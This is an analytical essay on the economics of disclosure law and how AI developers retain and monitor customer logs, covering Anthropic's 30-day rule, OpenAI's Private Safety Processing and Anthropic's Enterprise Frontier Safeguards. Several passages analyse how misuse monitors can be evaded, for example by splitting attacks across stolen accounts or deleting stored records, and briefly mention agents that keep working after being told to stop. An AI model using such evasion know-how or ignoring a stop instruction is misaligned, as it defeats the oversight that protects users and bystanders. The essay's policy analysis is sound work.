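A law that made firms publish whatever they know could end this concealment, but firms could avoid publishing bad news by not looking for it. In the model from Matthews and Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), a seller fails to test and disclose only if the law makes disclosure mandatory, a result they call paradoxical.

In a simple example, a product is risky with probability 0.2. The firm earns 110 if buyers know the product is safe, 60 if they know it is risky, and 100 if they know nobody has tested it. A test costs *c*. For a developer, a "test" could mean storing a month of logs and searching them for failures.

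Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests can expect to earn 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 60 − *c* = 100 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of the test. A firm that does not test earns 100, because buyers trust the law and take silence to mean that there is nothing to report. The firm therefore does not test, however little the test costs.

Suppose disclosure is voluntary and buyers treat silence as bad news. A silent firm then earns only 60, while testing still yields 100 − *c*, so the firm tests whenever *c* is below 40.

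Voluntary disclosure may work less well than this suggests, because the result depends on what buyers expect. If buyers assume that no firm tests, a silent firm earns 100. A firm that tests secretly earns 110 if it announces a good result and 100 if it hides a bad one. After paying for the test, it can expect 108 − *c*, so testing is worthwhile only if *c* is below 8. When a test costs between 8 and 40, there are two stable outcomes: firms test because buyers expect it, or they don't test because buyers don't expect it. Golding's model has the same pattern at moderate costs. Firms that are free to keep quiet therefore may not investigate, and they are most likely to do so where customers already treat a missing safety report as a warning.

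Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse a more general version, in which firms face different testing costs and choose their prices. They also find that firms test more under voluntary disclosure, because a firm can hide a bad result and because a firm that does not test suffers from buyers' suspicion that it is hiding something.

But in their model, a duty to disclose reduces testing without ending it, because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price. If demand falls linearly with price, the firm gains half as much from information under mandatory disclosure as society does. The small example leaves out this benefit by setting the average profit after a test equal to the profit without one. If a product known to be safe earned 115 instead of 110, testing under the duty would yield 104 − *c*, and the firm would test when *c*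 was below 4.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition for telling which. Their case for voluntary disclosure is that firms run more tests when they can withhold bad results. Buyers benefit because firms announce more good results. This case is weaker for safety monitoring, because a regulator who wants to know about dangerous failures gains nothing from the extra tests unless the firm quietly fixes the failures it finds.

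Firms left to themselves may also test too much. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure gives people an excessive incentive to acquire information and that sellers should have to disclose. In the small example, a firm facing a test cost of 30 pays it only to escape suspicion, and average earnings before that cost are no higher than if nobody had tested. Shavell distinguishes information that lets someone increase the value of the thing sold from information that only provides foreknowledge. Safety testing is therefore worth its cost only if somebody acts on the results.

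Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that Shavell's result assumes that buyer and seller know equally little at the start. In their example, ten years of living in a house have led its owner to suspect that there is water under the foundations. A surveyor could confirm it, and someone could then repair the damage. If owners must disclose survey results, those who have seen worrying signs avoid commissioning a survey and sell at the price of a house in unknown condition. Those who have seen encouraging signs commission surveys to set their houses apart, so the duty leads to surveys of the houses that are less likely to need repair.

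Developers are often in this homeowner's position, because complaints and odd results give them hints of a problem before any formal investigation. Bar-Gill and Porat consider a compromise in which the seller must disclose only after the sale, which discourages investigation less than a duty to disclose beforehand. This compromise would probably help less with AI, because developers sell a continuing service and customers who learn of a problem can leave the following month.

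### What would make the firm test again?

Different rules or circumstances can restore the incentive. The table starts from mandatory disclosure in the small example and changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Change | Expected profit with a test | Expected profit without one | The firm tests if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to test, with an expected fine of 15 for ignoring it | 100 − *c* | 85 | 15 |
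| The firm can repair a fault for 20 | 106 − *c* | 100 | 6 |
| The fault harms outsiders, the firm always pays for the harm, and it can repair the fault for 20 | 106 − *c* | 100 | 6 |
| The same, but the firm pays only for faults it knew about | 106 − *c* | 110 | Never |
| A fine of 500 for a fault the regulator finds, which happens one time in ten, and none for a fault the firm reports | 100 − *c* | 90 | 10 |

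**A duty to test.** The expected fine could come from a regulator that inspects one firm in four and sets the fine at 60. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be better if the government could control testing perfectly, but regulators know too little to do so. US rules, for example, require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. The rules for mattresses require a fire test but not a test for toxic smoke. An AI regulator would have the same trouble with failures nobody has thought of. A duty to keep logs may be more useful than a list of required tests, because investigators can search old logs for a new problem.

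Compulsory testing can also cost more than it is worth. In one of Golding's examples, testing leads firms to improve their products because they can prove the improvement to buyers. On a scale where the improvement is worth 0.25, society gains when a test costs about 0.20 and loses when it costs 0.25.

If a repair costing 20 raises a product's value from 60 to 110, the net gain is 30. When one product in five needs the repair, knowing about the fault is worth 6 on average. If only one in a hundred needed it, that knowledge would be worth 0.3. Firms therefore have much weaker commercial reasons to look for rare faults than for common ones, even when a rare fault could do enormous damage to other people.

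**Liability for harm.** Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory disclosure makes no difference if the victims are the firm's own customers, because customers who expect full compensation do not care about the risk. In the small example, strict liability makes testing worthwhile only if the firm can use the result, for instance to repair the fault. Otherwise, buyers would pay enough for the firm to earn 110 before damages in every case, and the firm would pay damages of 50 on a risky product. Its profits would again be 110 if the product is safe, 60 if it is risky and 100 on average if it is untested.

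Liability has a larger effect when the product harms people other than its buyers. Buyers then have no reason to pay less for a risky product, so without liability the firm earns 110 whether or not the fault exists and has no reason to look for it. If the firm must pay the 50 regardless of what it knew, a repair for 20 saves it money. If it must pay only for faults it knew about, testing can only add to its costs, so it prefers not to know. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, negligence law, which makes a firm pay only if it was careless, does not solve the problem. Firms take the legally required care in making the product and so avoid liability, and a duty to disclose then has the same effect on testing as before.

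Even strict liability deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay. If the firm in the example could pay at most 10 of the 50, it would not spend 20 on a repair.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, a 1994 article by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, studies lower penalties for offenders who report themselves. Suppose a regulator catches one offender in ten and fines those it catches 500, so an offender who keeps quiet expects to pay 50. If the regulator charges those who confess slightly less than 50, offenders will confess. The law deters offences about as well as before, and the regulator saves the cost of investigating those who confess.

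The offenders in that model know what they have done, whereas the firm in the small example has to pay *c* to test for a fault. If it does not test, it expects to pay 0.2 × 50 = 10 in fines and is left with 90. If it tests and reports any fault for a reduced fine of 50, it expects 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × (60 − 50) − *c*, or 90 − *c*. The reduced fine makes the firm willing to report a fault it already knows about but gives it no reason to test for one. If the firm had to pay the full 500 after reporting, testing would yield only 0 − *c*. The firm will test only if the fine for reporting is lower than the expected fine for staying silent, as in the last row of the table.

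Firms may avoid checking whether they comply with environmental law because they fear that regulators will use the findings against them. *Environmental Self-Auditing*, a 2000 article by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, examines this problem. The law has to encourage firms both to look for violations and to fix them, and the article proposes making fines depend on how hard a firm investigated. Effort is difficult to observe, so regulators would need a proxy for it. An AI developer's search records might serve, since they show which logs staff examined and when. However, a firm that expects no penalty has less reason to prevent faults in the first place. Aviation regulators have long used similar arrangements.

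Raising the penalty for concealment can reduce disclosure. Dye studies sellers who must pay damages to buyers if they are caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. These sellers disclose less often when the damages or the chance of detection rises. One likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller discloses nothing, which makes silence more profitable. A fine paid to the government would not have this effect on the price.

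### How AI differs from the models

In the disclosure models, a firm starts out uninformed and pays to learn. An AI service, however, produces logs as it runs, and the firm needs some of them to bill customers and find bugs, which makes safety searches cheaper. Suppose storing the logs costs 8, searching them costs 2, and a search is worth 6 to the firm when the fault is repairable. The firm would not store the logs just to search them for faults, but if it already stores them for commercial purposes, the search adds only 2 and is worthwhile even under mandatory disclosure.

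If a ban on training removed the firm's main reason for storing logs, the firm would have to pay the full cost of 10 for the safety search alone, and would give up the search. Anthropic's case is some evidence against assuming that this is common. The company is not allowed to train on its business customers' content, yet it introduced its 30-day storage rule for safety reasons, at some risk to its sales.

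In these models, a firm also knows whatever information it has. In practice, a developer can hold evidence of a failure for months without knowing about it, as Anthropic did with its models' intrusions into real organisations. A law that covers only known incidents gives developers a reason not to read their logs. Giving a regulator the power to search the logs would remove that reason, provided the law also set a minimum storage period. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can establish what a firm knew, for instance through subpoenas and testimony under oath. That assumption would be more realistic if firms kept good logs and stored them for longer.

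The largest difference is that the buyers in Polinsky and Shavell's model are themselves in danger, so firms lose sales when buyers suspect a risk. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into were bystanders. A bank choosing a coding agent cares whether the agent will damage the bank, but it has little reason to pay less because the same model helped someone attack a hospital. It may even pay more for a service that stores no data.

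Demsetz described the same difficulty with factory smoke. The homeowners together might pay the factory to reduce it, but each one's share of the harm is small and organising them costs too much. Possible victims of AI misuse are even harder to organise, since most do not know they are at risk. If buyers ignore harm to outsiders, they also do not punish developers for staying silent about it, so unravelling never begins. The main advantage of voluntary disclosure is that a duty to disclose can discourage testing that the market would otherwise encourage. That advantage largely disappears when the market encourages little testing. Developers under a duty to disclose might still avoid testing for fear of lawsuits or public anger, but letting them keep bad results private would not by itself give them a reason to test.

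## What happened when business customers refused to let developers keep their data?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data storage to use its most capable models, even if their contracts promised zero data retention (ZDR). After many customers objected, Anthropic gave way on 1 September. By late November, both Anthropic and OpenAI were introducing customer-held monitoring, in which logs stay under the customer's control while the developer's automated systems scan them. Many of the records still exist, but they have moved to the customers' own storage, where the developers' staff cannot read them.

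### The 30-day rule

The rule covered what Anthropic calls Mythos-class models. These included Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, mainly against cyberattacks and biological misuse, so that Anthropic can offer it more widely. Anthropic applied the rule on every platform that offered these models and planned to extend it to later models of similar ability.

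The rule changed nothing for most users, because Anthropic already stored conversations on consumer plans and in its business chat product. It affected organisations with zero retention, whether they bought Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These organisations could still limit storage to part of their work. For example, a bank that bought directly from Anthropic could turn on retention in the one workspace where its engineers used Fable 5 and keep zero retention in the others. On Microsoft's service, the bank would have needed a separate subscription to do this.

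Besides needing to compare many requests, Anthropic said it wanted to be cautious with a model whose abilities had increased so much. It said its employees could open a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers did this work, using software that prevented copying and downloading, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they opened a conversation. Eligible customers could supply their own encryption keys.

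At first Anthropic said that it would delete data after 30 days unless they were part of a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them. It later replaced the investigation exception with one for data that its automated safety systems had flagged. The new exception probably covers more conversations, since a classifier can flag something that nobody goes on to investigate.

Customers of Amazon Bedrock also received conflicting accounts of where their data would go. Anthropic's help page stated that the data would stay in the customer's AWS environment, but InfoQ reported that customers had to let AWS send the data to Anthropic. The plan may have changed before the launch. A bank's compliance officer who read both accounts could not have known which company would hold the bank's log.

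In a report that Metz quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Buyers already have little reason to pay for the protection of outsiders. If a competitor offers a similar model without storing customers' data, the more cautious developer loses sales and some of the traffic it wanted to monitor.

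### Why customers refused

CX Today reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. This probably overstates the law, since companies routinely let suppliers store data for them under contract. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the objections more specifically, based on discussions with more than 100 customers.

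According to Anthropic, these customers generally understood why retention helped security, but found it hard to use models that required it. A company that lets another supplier store its data may have to notify all of its own customers and rewrite its contracts with them. It also has internal rules on how to store and audit sensitive data. Human review was a separate problem because regulated firms hold privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see them. Even a carefully vetted Anthropic employee might not be allowed to see such material when opening a flagged conversation.

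Some large technology companies and contractors had broader worries about data security. Global Security Mag reported that Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen had restricted AI models over these concerns. One accusation was that developers learn from their customers' know-how. A bank's prompts reveal how it detects fraud and organises its software, and a developer that trained its next model on them could sell that knowledge to the bank's competitors.

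Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. OpenAI says that since March 2023 it has not trained on data from its API, the interface through which other companies' programs call its models, unless the customer opted in. These denials address only part of the charge, because a developer could also learn something commercially useful by studying which tasks its customers automate. That possibility does not show that either company has done so.

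The contracts already prohibited training without permission, so a customer who doubted that promise would not have been satisfied by another one. Such a customer wanted the developer to be unable to read the logs even if it broke its promise. This helps explain why the negotiations were about storage locations and encryption keys rather than the wording of the training ban.

The ARC Prize Foundation objected for a different reason. It tests how well AI models solve unfamiliar puzzles, and it keeps some questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. It declined to run its verified tests rather than expose those questions, so a rule that Anthropic had introduced for safety deprived the public of an independent measurement of what a model could do. The foundation had reason to refuse even if it trusted Anthropic not to cheat, since a private test is useful partly because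 other people can see that the developer had no opportunity to keep the questions.

### How OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) said that OpenAI would continue to offer zero retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP). It also pointed out that some other frontier models were available only to customers who let the provider keep sensitive content.

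The two companies nevertheless agreed that checking single requests was not enough for safety monitoring. OpenAI said it needed some context over time to detect risks such as users who coordinate across accounts and an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). This agreement is some evidence that Anthropic's safety argument was more than an excuse for collecting data, because OpenAI was using zero retention as a selling point and had little commercial reason to concede the point.

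Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by an AI consulting firm, summarises OpenAI's guide for customers who set up the system. Combined with OpenAI's own description, it gives the following sequence:

1. The customer sets up storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account.
2. Automated classifiers check each request and response, as they already did under zero retention.
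3. If a classifier refers an exchange for further checking, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the exchange and writes it to the customer's storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy of the text.
5. Automated systems examine related exchanges together.
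6. If they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to take action against the account.
7. The customer investigates with its own records, and may choose to send some of them to OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the records. OpenAI says that its staff do not get access to the content even after an alert. The exception for images of possible child sexual abuse still applies.

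The third step limits what the system can find. The thief in the earlier example maps a bank's payments system through forty requests that each look routine. If no classifier refers any of them, the system stores only those that the sampling rule selects. At an assumed sampling rate of 5%, it would keep two of the forty on average. Sampling reduces comparisons even more, because the system can compare the text of two requests only if it has kept both. Of the 780 possible pairs, it would keep about two on average. The system should therefore work much better against attackers who arouse mild suspicion, such as those who send many variations of a forbidden prompt, than against attackers whose requests all look innocent.

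OpenAI has also reserved the right to store more. According to its current documentation, it can make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, after written notice, and impose one of two other arrangements. The first is Private Retention, the encrypted storage mentioned earlier. OpenAI's staff may not read this content unless the law requires it, which suggests that OpenAI could have it opened in at least some circumstances. The second is Safety Retention, which lets staff read content that a classifier has flagged. OpenAI may impose it if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

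OpenAI's promise of zero retention is therefore conditional, much as Anthropic's was. The main difference is that Anthropic's June rule applied to everyone who used a covered model, while OpenAI's documentation provides for decisions about individual customers. This spares ordinary banks and hospitals from retention, but OpenAI must suspect a customer before it starts keeping readable records, and by then the customer's earlier requests may already be gone.

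### How Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and said that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the new system was ready. It opened a public beta of EFS on 23 November, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). For nearly twelve weeks, about as long as the June rule had lasted, eligible customers could use these models without the storage that Anthropic still described as necessary for effective detection. If someone had attacked slowly through one of their accounts during that time and triggered no flag, Anthropic would have had no stored text to search afterwards.

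Under EFS, the customer still has to keep its prompts and responses for 30 days, according to Metz, but may keep them in its own cloud account. The system works as follows:

1. The customer provides storage with Amazon or Google and controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit log.
2. Anthropic transfers each prompt and response to that storage and promptly deletes its temporary copy.
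3. Anthropic's software, which the cloud company runs, carries out occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for signs of stolen credentials and for agents that exceed what their users intended.
4. If it finds something, it creates a report called a Safety Case. This lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the relevant transcripts, but does not include their text.
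5. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which has received an alert and some metadata but cannot open the content.

In Anthropic's announcement, a Wells Fargo representative said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the cloud company charges for storing and moving data. Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models told Metz that these fees would be "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage.

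Storing the records does not give the customer full access to them. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that they may contain the model's reasoning as well as prompts and responses, and that they are in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly. One likely reason for the format is that competitors could use a model's reasoning to train their own models. The bank's records would then contain what each company considers its own valuable property. Anthropic's software scans them, but neither company's staff can simply open them.

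A Safety Case identifies a suspicious transcript by number, so the bank's reviewer needs some way to read it, such as a tool that decrypts the flagged record or the bank's own ordinary log. A bank on Amazon Bedrock that relied on its own log would have to turn it on before an attack.

| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | OpenAI's Private Retention | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
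| Records in storage | All prompts and outputs | Flagged exchanges and a sample of others | Flagged exchanges and a sample of others | Prompts and outputs, possibly with the model's reasoning |
| Location | Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer's Amazon or Microsoft account | OpenAI's servers | Customer's Amazon or Google account |
| Encryption keys | Developer or cloud company, unless an eligible customer supplies its own | Customer, if it turns on customer-managed keys | Customer, in the design that OpenAI previewed in August | Customer |
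| What the developer's staff receive | Flagged conversations | Type and severity of the risk | Type and severity of the risk | An alert and monitoring metadata |
| Who may read the text | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | Customer; OpenAI only if the customer shares it | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it | Customer's security team, for flagged transcripts |

In a statement quoted by CX Today, Anthropic said EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". This is roughly true of privacy from Anthropic's staff, but less true of privacy from everyone else. Under strict zero retention, no text remains for an attacker to steal or a court to demand, whereas EFS leaves a month of encrypted records in the customer's account.

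Neither system covers all of a customer's activity. EFS covers requests through Anthropic's main programming interface but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or agents that Anthropic hosts, according to Exame. OpenAI likewise excludes its hosted agents from zero retention and Private Retention, according to its documentation. It keeps monitoring logs of those agents for up to 30 days by default and other session data until the customer deletes them. Hosted agents have to save their work between steps, which may explain the exclusion. As a result of the exclusion, the developers keep more data from some of the agents they host than from agents that run on a customer's computers.

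### Human review by the customer

Under the June rule, a trained reviewer at Anthropic could read a flagged conversation and compare it with attacks on other companies. With customer-held monitoring, the customer's security team does this job instead. The team knows which engineers are on holiday and whether anyone has scheduled a security test, so it can often recognise a false alarm that would puzzle an outsider.

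It also has to review a large volume of alerts. As Help Net Security wrote, "the alert queue is now yours to staff". Suppose a bank's agents hold 10,000 conversations a day, one of which is an attack. The bank would receive about 147 false alarms a day, or more than 220 for each attack it caught, at the detection and false-alarm rates Brown and colleagues measured for their cross-request monitor. Commercial systems may well do better, and they can combine many alerts into one case. But a bank with too few reviewers could still miss the alert for a real attack, and Anthropic could not read the conversation to correct the mistake.

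Customers' incentives also vary by case. A bank whose credentials have been stolen has good reason to investigate thoroughly and tell the developer, because it wants to find the thief, but a company that is itself misusing the model has no such reason. The Chinese company that used Claude to run fake dating profiles probably would not have reported itself after receiving a Safety Case. Anthropic still gets an alert in such cases and could ask questions or close the account, but it would have to rely on a category and some metadata, without reading what the customer had written.

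Platforms that resell access to a model are the hardest case, because the misuse may come from their users. In Anthropic's announcement of EFS, Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, welcomed it because "customer data and identities never leave our side". Its customers can reasonably want that, but the life scientists in Anthropic's virus case also reached Claude through a platform that concealed their requests. Eligibility checks might exclude such a platform from EFS if Anthropic could identify it beforehand.

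Anthropic says it will not use EFS data to train models or classifiers, according to Exame. This promise addresses the charge about know-how, but it also slows improvement of the safety classifiers. When a bank's reviewer determines that an alert was false, the conversation that triggered it would be a useful example for correcting the classifier. The reviewer can report the verdict, but Anthropic cannot learn from the text unless the customer agrees to share it.

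### Attacks spread over several customers

When Anthropic announced EFS, it said that effective detection requires comparing data "across time and accounts". A bank's storage contains what the scan needs if all the accounts belong to that bank, but if they belong to different companies, each company's storage contains only part of the attack, encrypted with that company's keys. Neither developer said in its announcement whether its software can compare the text of requests from different customers. The emphasis on separate custody suggests that it cannot do so freely, though this is an inference from the design.

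In the earlier example, a thief's 300 variations of a forbidden prompt stood out against one bank's usual 3,000 mildly suspicious requests a month. If the thief instead stole keys from ten similar banks and sent 30 variations through each, the extra 30 requests would be well within each bank's normal monthly fluctuation.

Combining the counts from all ten banks would not help much. The attack would add 300 requests to a normal total of 30,000, which typically varies by about 173 by chance, so an excess of 300 is fairly common. Software that could compare the texts might find that 300 requests from ten unrelated banks were versions of the same prompt. Metadata therefore can't fully replace the logs for detecting this kind of attack.

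The threat is realistic. Abdullahi describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which attackers used several AI agents against roughly 50 organisations and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This shows that attackers already divide their work among agents, and dividing it among stolen accounts would be a small further step. It does not show that they spread their requests over 50 customers' accounts, since the organisations were their targets.

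### Later searches and outside checks

Customer-held monitoring does not necessarily shorten the period a developer can search. The June rule, PSP and EFS all keep ordinary records for 30 days. If Anthropic discovered a new type of attack, it could in principle update its scanning software to detect the attack and search every EFS customer's records from the past month. PSP would allow a narrower search, because many exchanges never enter the storage.

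Anthropic could search 481 million of its own transcripts, and restart models partway through them, without asking a customer. An investigation that required people to read an EFS customer's transcripts, or to rerun them with altered evidence, would need the customer's cooperation, because the customer has agreed to automated safety monitoring but not to open-ended research on its records. A customer that kept its own readable logs for longer than a month could also make possible an investigation that the June rule would not have allowed.

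Customer control creates another risk. An intruder who takes over a company's cloud account, not just its API key, might be able to delete the records or disable the encryption key. The failed scan should alert the developer, but it would not show what the missing records contained.

Outsiders will also find it difficult to judge how well these systems work. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considered OpenAI's design entirely feasible but expected verification to be the hard part. A customer can check whether an alert was correct, but it may never learn about an attack that produced no alert. The developer knows how many alerts its software produced, but cannot read the unflagged conversations to estimate how many attacks the software missed. An independent evaluator would need each customer's permission or would have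 to plant test attacks in customers' traffic.

Gogia also said that in August Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic largely adopted OpenAI's proposed arrangement. OpenAI had also changed its position, since customers who adopt PSP must store some records for 30 days, while ordinary zero retention leaves none.

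Technical safeguards could replace some of the missing trust. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk abstract by Tetali, who leads work on private infrastructure at OpenAI, mentions encryption and remote attestation, which lets a computer prove to an outsider which software it is running. A customer could use attestation to confirm that a scanner produces only the permitted alerts. The abstract also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because a developer has to change its detection software quickly when attackers change their methods, and each new version could in theory reveal something the old one did not.

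### Where the systems stood in December 2026

OpenAI began introducing PSP in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. The system is for eligible businesses, not ChatGPT's consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. EFS was still in beta at the start of December. It was available through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's service was still to come. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tested it privately, Abdullahi reports.

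Anthropic and OpenAI have explained why cross-request monitoring should help and how their designs protect privacy, but neither Anthropic's September announcement nor OpenAI's August preview gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. A useful test would plant the same simulated attacks in traffic under zero retention, customer-held monitoring and developer-held storage, then compare how many each arrangement catches. Banks already hire security testers to attack their own systems, so they could run part of this test themselves.

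OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which would further restrict its own access to customer data. Under zero retention, a developer's computers still briefly process readable text. Private Inference uses confidential computing, in which a protected area of the hardware processes the data and hides it even from the company that operates the machine. OpenAI started a closed test with a small group of companies in late November and has not announced a date for a wider release, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Safety classifiers would presumably also have to run inside the protected area, because a classifier outside it could not read the data.

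### Models that send the developer no logs

A customer that rejects all of these arrangements can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download. If the bank installs such a model on its own servers, its prompts, outputs and metadata never reach the developer, so the developer cannot scan for misuse, receive an alert or close an account. The bank can do its own monitoring and may be good at spotting stolen credentials, but it sees only its own traffic and has no developer to warn it about an attack on another bank.

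Making storage compulsory may reduce the number of attacks a developer catches, because some customers may leave for models that nobody monitors. Suppose that a monitor catches 55% of attacks without stored records and 65.8% with them, as in the tests by Brown and colleagues. If a share *f* of the attacks would have passed through the departing customers' accounts, the developer catches 65.8% × (1 − *f*) of the original attacks. This is more than 55% only if *f* is below about 16%.

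By the same calculation, customer-held monitoring could be worthwhile even if it is less effective for each customer. If it catches 60% of attacks and no customers leave, it does as well as developer-held storage that drives away 9% of customers. These figures come from one experiment with simulated attacks, so they only illustrate the trade-off. The real threshold would be higher if stored records made a larger difference, or if departing customers chose another developer that checks each request under zero retention.

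Customers who leave also differ from attackers. A bank that moves to its own servers may take with it a lot of harmless traffic and very few attacks, so the developer would lose revenue but little ability to detect misuse. An attacker who wants to avoid monitoring can download an open-weight model either way, and has reason to use a hosted model mainly when it is more capable or when a stolen account makes it free.

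## Do privacy rules and lawsuits make firms keep less?

A large bank can negotiate with a developer over who stores its logs, but someone who uses a chatbot at home cannot and depends on privacy law, which in Europe limits how long a developer may keep a conversation. Lawsuits can make developers keep more data, because a court may order them to keep chats that users have deleted. There is good evidence that privacy law reduces how much data firms store in general. There is much less evidence about AI logs, and no documented case of an AI developer cutting its logging because of a lawsuit.

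### What European law lets a developer keep

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no fixed deadline for deleting a chat log. Under *purpose limitation*, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Under *storage limitation*, it may keep data that identify people only for as long as those purposes require. A developer that wants to keep prompts for 30 days to catch slow attacks must say so and be able to explain why a week would not be enough.

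The developer also needs a legal ground for keeping the data. It can often rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the interests of the people in the logs. Network and information security counts as such an interest under the GDPR's preamble, provided the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Cross-request detection fits this description fairly well. It is harder to justify searching old customer chats for a kind of failure that nobody had imagined when the company stored them, because possible future usefulness is not a specified purpose. The developer could argue that the new search is compatible with its original security purpose, or rely on the GDPR's more lenient rules for scientific research. If a regulator disagreed, it could fine the company up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

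People can demand that a company erase their data when it no longer needs the data, when they withdraw consent, or when they object and the company has no overriding reason to keep processing it. Exceptions cover duties under EU or national law, legal claims, and research that erasure would seriously impair. There is no exception for security, but a developer can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds, such as an open investigation into the account. A thief under investigation therefore probably can't destroy the evidence by requesting deletion. An ordinary user whose chats nobody has flagged is much more likely to succeed, so deletion requests mostly remove unflagged records that a later search would need.

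The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, but free text is hard to anonymise. A person can be recognisable from the story they tell, and removing the story may also remove the evidence of what the model did.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One clause would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems. Another would narrow the definition of personal data, so that coded records might not count as personal for a firm that has no realistic way to identify anyone in them. The EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject the narrower definition. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve the changes before they become law.

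The proposal would leave the principle of storage limitation in place. It would also be stricter than the current rules in one respect, because a company that used the AI clause would have to give people an unconditional right to object. A developer would probably avoid the clause for its misuse logs and keep citing security.

### How much less do firms store?

The best general evidence comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez-Hernández, Dean Li and Sida Peng. They used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar US firms before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. EU firms reduced their data storage by 26% and their computing by 15% relative to the US firms. These differences measure the law's effect if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The researchers estimate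 that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

They also found that data and computing are strong complements, so a firm with less data cannot easily compensate with more analysis. This is discouraging for safety monitoring because a developer that stores fewer logs may also spend less on searching them.

The 26% figure does not apply directly to safety logs, though, because the cloud provider's records show how much data a firm stored but not what kind. Firms may have deleted old marketing lists and duplicate files but kept their security logs, which the GDPR gives them reasonable grounds to keep. Even if a developer did lose 26% of its sessions at random, the upper bound on the incident rate in the earlier example of 100,000 sessions without an incident would rise only from about 3 per 100,000 to about 4.

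In *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (2009), Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker studied US state laws restricting hospitals' disclosure of patient information, which varied between states and over time. They estimate that these laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records by about 24%. In states without such laws, hospitals were more likely to adopt electronic records when others nearby had done so, presumably because they could exchange information. The laws largely removed this effect.

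Those laws limited disclosure rather than storage, yet hospitals still created fewer electronic records. An AI developer gets most of the value of its logs from searching them itself, so a similar limit on sharing would probably affect its logging less. Such a limit could do more damage to a shared database of AI incidents, because joining one is worthwhile only if other firms contribute.

Better records also appear to have saved lives. In *Can Health Care Information Technology Save Babies?* (2011), Miller and Tucker found that a 10% increase in births at hospitals with electronic records reduced newborn deaths by 16 per 100,000 live births. The reduction was mainly in deaths from conditions that require careful monitoring. There is no comparable estimate of the harm prevented by storing AI logs for an extra month.

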